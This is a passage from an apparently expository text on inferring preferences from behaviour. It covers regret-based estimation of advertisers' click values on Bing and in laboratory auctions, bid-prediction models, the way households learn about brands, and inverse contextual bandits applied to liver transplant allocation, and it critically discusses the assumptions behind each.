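Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They chose nine accounts in one industry whose bids changed often, up to several times an hour, which suggests that software set them. Each account had many *listings*, or individual ads with their own bids. For each listing, they chose the value that minimized the advertiser's relative loss compared with the best fixed bid.

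Bids averaged about 60% of the inferred value. In a typical account, the bids on about 30% of listings were consistent with some value and almost no regret. Relative losses on the other listings were spread fairly evenly up to about 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that bidding on many of these other listings was still in a learning phase. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) applies the same approach to some of the most active bidders in six markets.

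High regret has other possible causes, though. If a shop ran out of stock on Wednesday, a click would be worth less from then on, and no single value would fit the whole week. Nekipelov and colleagues raise this possibility for a few listings whose average bid exceeded the inferred value. They also choose the value that makes each advertiser look as competent as the record allows, so the true losses may be larger.

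The Bing data don't include what a click was worth to any advertiser, so they can't show whether the 60% is right. An advertiser's own sales records would be an obvious check.

### A test with known values

*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) used data that could test the method. In the experiment, 120 people played advertisers in groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. The experimenters randomly assigned each player a value between 21 and 45 coins per click. Some players knew their value, and others had to work it out from their earnings.

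Half the groups used the generalized second-price rule. The other half used the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) rule, under which the best bid is always one's true value. Nisan and Noti estimated the values from the second half of each session, after most of the initial learning. These are the typical errors (root mean square), as a percentage of the true value:

| Method | VCG | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
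| Lowest regret | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| Average bid | 23.4% | |
| Best response to the others' bids | | 28.9% |
| Equilibrium with VCG-like prices | | 30.6% |

Assuming low regret worked about as well as making the stronger assumptions, although only its advantage over the last method was statistically significant. The players never settled into an equilibrium and changed their bids more often as the session went on.

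The errors also varied with the player's value. Players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest lost more than half. The low-value players kept bidding too much, perhaps because sensible bids repeatedly got them the worst positions. The method therefore overestimated their values, by an average of 37% for the lowest value in the second-price auctions. Because values were assigned at random, the overbidding can't be due to differences between the people who received low values and those who received high ones.

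*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) improved the estimates by averaging all the candidate values, weighting each in proportion to $\exp(-\lambda \times \text{regret})$ so that values implying less regret count for more. In one of its examples, a laboratory game, pairs of people repeatedly chose between two options, and the observer had to infer a payoff whose true value was 10. Regret was lowest at 13, but rose steeply above 13 and only slowly below it. Values below 13 were therefore almost as plausible as 13 itself, and the weighted average was about 10.2.

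In the auction experiment, this reduced the typical error from 8.0 to 5.1 coins under the second-price rule and from 6.3 to 4.2 under VCG. It helped because the regret of low-value players rose slowly toward lower values, so the average moved down toward the true value. The reverse was true for high-value players.

### Predicting the next bid

Knowing what a click is worth to an advertiser isn't enough to predict its next bid, which also depends on how it learns. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, therefore estimated both. They used two weeks of Bing data on 13 search terms, with several thousand bidders. They first estimated each bidder's value with the quantal-regret method, which assumes no particular learning rule, and then fitted a rule to the changes in its bids. One such rule is a gradient step:

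$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \eta\, u_t'(b_t)$$

Here $u_t(b)$ is what bid $b$ would have earned in hour $t$, given the estimated value, and $\eta$ is the step size.

In an ordinary test, the models predicted the last tenth of each bidder's record. In a harder test, the models were fitted to night-time bids and then predicted daytime bids on days when these were clearly higher. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the actual bid, leaving out extreme cases. Errors can build up over a series of predictions, and the series differed in length, so only errors in the same column are comparable.

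| Model | Ordinary test | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient learner | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Random forest (machine learning from past bids) | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Prophet (a standard forecasting tool) | 11.4% | 19.1% |
| Best response to the previous hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |

The machine-learning models did slightly better while conditions stayed the same, and the gradient learner did better after conditions changed. Part of its advantage came from using the latest clicks and prices, while the machine-learning models used only bids. When Noti and Syrgkanis added this information to a neural network that had been the worst model in the night-to-day test, the network's error fell almost to the gradient learner's.

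They then modelled bidders as caring about their ads' visibility as well as clicks. This lowered the average error in the ordinary test from 12.0% to 10.8%. (As printed, their formula rewards distance from the bidder's target visibility, which looks like a sign error.) They see the improvement as strong evidence that advertisers value being seen. But they chose the two extra numbers for each bidder to improve its predicted bids, so these numbers may also compensate for a wrong learning rule.

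If advertisers do value visibility, the inferred value of a click will be wrong. In the two-bid example, if the added visibility from each step up (from 6 to 10 clicks, and from 10 to 14) is worth 2 dollars an hour, the zero-regret range for the value of a click falls from 1.00–1.50 dollars to 0.50–1.00 dollars. The observer can calculate what other bids would have won, but still has to know which results the advertiser cares about.

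### Shoppers who learn what a brand is like

Shoppers also learn by choosing, but a shop can't calculate how much a household would have liked the detergent it didn't buy. Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, dealt with this by modeling the household's beliefs. In their model, households don't know exactly how good each brand is and learn from using it and from advertising, while their tastes, such as how much they care about quality and price, stay fixed.

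A simplified version shows how this works. A household expects a brand to have quality $m$, and each use gives it a noisy impression $z$ of the true quality. If its initial uncertainty is as large as the noise in one impression, then after $n$ earlier uses the next one changes its belief to

$$m + \frac{z-m}{n+2}$$

The first use moves the belief halfway to the new impression, and the eleventh only a twelfth of the way. A disappointing bottle should therefore put off a new customer much more than a regular customer. We have no reason to expect a change in taste to depend on how many bottles someone has used. Researchers can therefore separate learning from changes in taste by comparing households that shop in the same week at the same prices but differ in their experience of the brand.

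A household's response to price changes shows how much quality it will give up to save money. Long-standing customers' choices show the most about tastes, because these customers' beliefs have mostly settled, while new customers' choices show more about what people believe before they try a brand.

Habit can look like learning here too. Suppose each household has a 20% chance of buying an unfamiliar brand on any shopping trip. After the first purchase, the chance rises to 40% for the half who like the brand and falls to 8% for the rest. Once everyone has tried it, the average is 24%. A habit that raised every household's chance to 24% would produce the same total sales. Researchers can tell the two apart using records of individual households, because learning makes some households more likely to buy the brand again and others less likely.

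These records could also reflect tastes that differed from the start. In that case, households that like the brand should tend to buy it sooner and more often. If all households began with the same belief and learned only by trying the brand, the time until the first purchase wouldn't predict how often they bought it later. Households probably differ in both tastes and initial beliefs, and the researcher has to assume how each varies.

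The estimates also depend on other assumptions. The researcher sees the purchase but not the impression it left, and so has to assume how noisy impressions are and how people combine them. The researcher also has to fix a scale for quality, because choices reveal only quality multiplied by how much the household cares about it. Finally, a household may avoid an unfamiliar brand because it dislikes uncertainty. If the model leaves out this dislike, the researcher would infer that the household expects the brand to be bad.

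The distinction matters to a company deciding whether to hand out free samples, which could win over people who don't know the brand but would do little for those who know it and dislike it. Rawat and Rust say that a main reason to infer preferences, instead of only summarizing behavior, is to predict the effects of changes like this that have no close precedent.

Purchase records don't include an independent measure of taste. A blind comparison of unlabeled products could provide one, at least for quality, and a free-sample trial could test the model's predictions.

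Many field applications don't model learning. One inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published use of IRL in a real-world setting. If a newcomer took a slower road because they didn't know about a faster one, ordinary IRL would still infer that they preferred the slower road.

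### Who gets the next liver

Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, study decisions that changed over 25 years. When a donated liver becomes available, someone has to choose among the patients waiting for one. The model treats all these decisions as the work of a single decision-maker who is still learning which patients to favor. Each possible match $a$ has a list of features $x_a$, such as the patient's age and blood test results. The decision-maker gives the features weights $\rho_t$ and chooses $a$ with a probability proportional to

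$$\exp(\alpha\,\rho_t\cdot x_a)$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes the choices more consistent. The weights for each decision are a random draw from the decision-maker's current belief about the right weights. A choice has no effect on which livers and patients arrive later, so the decision-maker doesn't have to plan ahead.

Hüyük and colleagues offer two versions. In the *Bayesian* version, the decision-maker sees how well each match turned out and updates its beliefs about the true weights by Bayes' rule. The observer doesn't see these results, so the algorithm alternates between inferring them and revising its estimate of the beliefs. It recovers both the changing beliefs and the true weights. In the *drifting* version, the average weights change by small random steps, much as in the PsyTrack model of mice. This version requires no learning rule, but it doesn't recover the true weights.

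Hüyük and colleagues tested both on real patient data with simulated decision-makers whose beliefs they knew. The error below is the sum of the differences between the estimated and actual average weights, averaged over time:

| Simulated decision-maker | Bayesian version | Drifting version | Equal weights throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns by Bayes' rule | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Learns everything halfway through | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
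| Learns, then partly forgets | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

When the decision-maker learned everything at once, the Bayesian version did only slightly better than assuming equal weights throughout, so using the wrong learning rule hurt performance here too. T-REX, which assumes that later behavior earns more reward, did much worse than equal weights at finding the true weights. In this setting, later results can be worse because later patients are sicker, even when the decisions have improved.

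### A new scoring rule in the middle of the record

To analyse the real decisions, Hüyük and colleagues applied the drifting version to records from the American transplant network from 1995 to 2020. They sampled 2,500 donated livers and compared each recipient with two other patients on the waiting list at the time. They used eight features, including three blood measurements: creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail; INR, which is higher when blood clots slowly; and bilirubin, which builds up when the liver fails.

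In 2000, INR and creatinine were the least important features. Their importance then rose, fell toward the end of the decade and rose again from 2015. Bilirubin gained importance only from 2008. The changes in INR and creatinine match the history of policy, although the model had no information about it. In 2002, the network introduced MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease that gives these two measurements the most weight. Later, more patients received priority as exceptions to the score, for example because of liver cancer, and in 2015 the network capped this extra priority.

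The match suggests that the weights track real changes in who received livers, but it also makes learning a less likely explanation. Suppose two patients differ only in INR, and the one with the higher value gets the liver 52% of the time in one year and 73% of the time several years later. With $\alpha = 1$ and a difference of one unit, the weight on INR rises from 0.08 to 0.99. The estimated weight would be the same whether doctors had learned that a high INR signals danger, had come to care more about the most urgent cases, or were following a new rule about whom to put first.

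Nothing in the analysis favors learning over the other two explanations. The drifting version has no learning rule, and Hüyük and colleagues deliberately left out whether patients survived. They argue that real allocation depends on scores calculated from such features, and that including survival would require strong assumptions about how it changes beliefs. Both are reasonable grounds for describing policy this way, but the resulting model doesn't link the changing weights to anything doctors experienced, so what is labeled a belief could equally be a drifting reward.

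Hüyük and colleagues note that waiting time was the dominant factor before MELD, but the weights for 2000 leave it out because it isn't among the eight features. They also removed everyone who never received a transplant, so the comparison seems to exclude people who died waiting. They report each feature's importance as a share of the total, which can fall just because another feature's weight has grown.

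Hüyük and colleagues claim only to describe how decision-makers in effect behave, not to identify their real intentions. They recommend using the method to test expectations formed in advance, and warn against running it first and then looking for explanations of the trends it shows. Their own account of bilirubin comes close to what they warn against, since they had already seen the result when they suggested that bilirubin's importance became apparent once patients were generally sicker.

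These records contain no independent measure of the doctors' preferences. The policy history is independent of the model, but it documents what the rules required, not what doctors wanted or believed. Differences between hospitals could help separate learning from compliance. A national rule should change decisions everywhere at about the same time, while doctors who learn from their own patients should change their decisions at different times, depending on how those patients fared.
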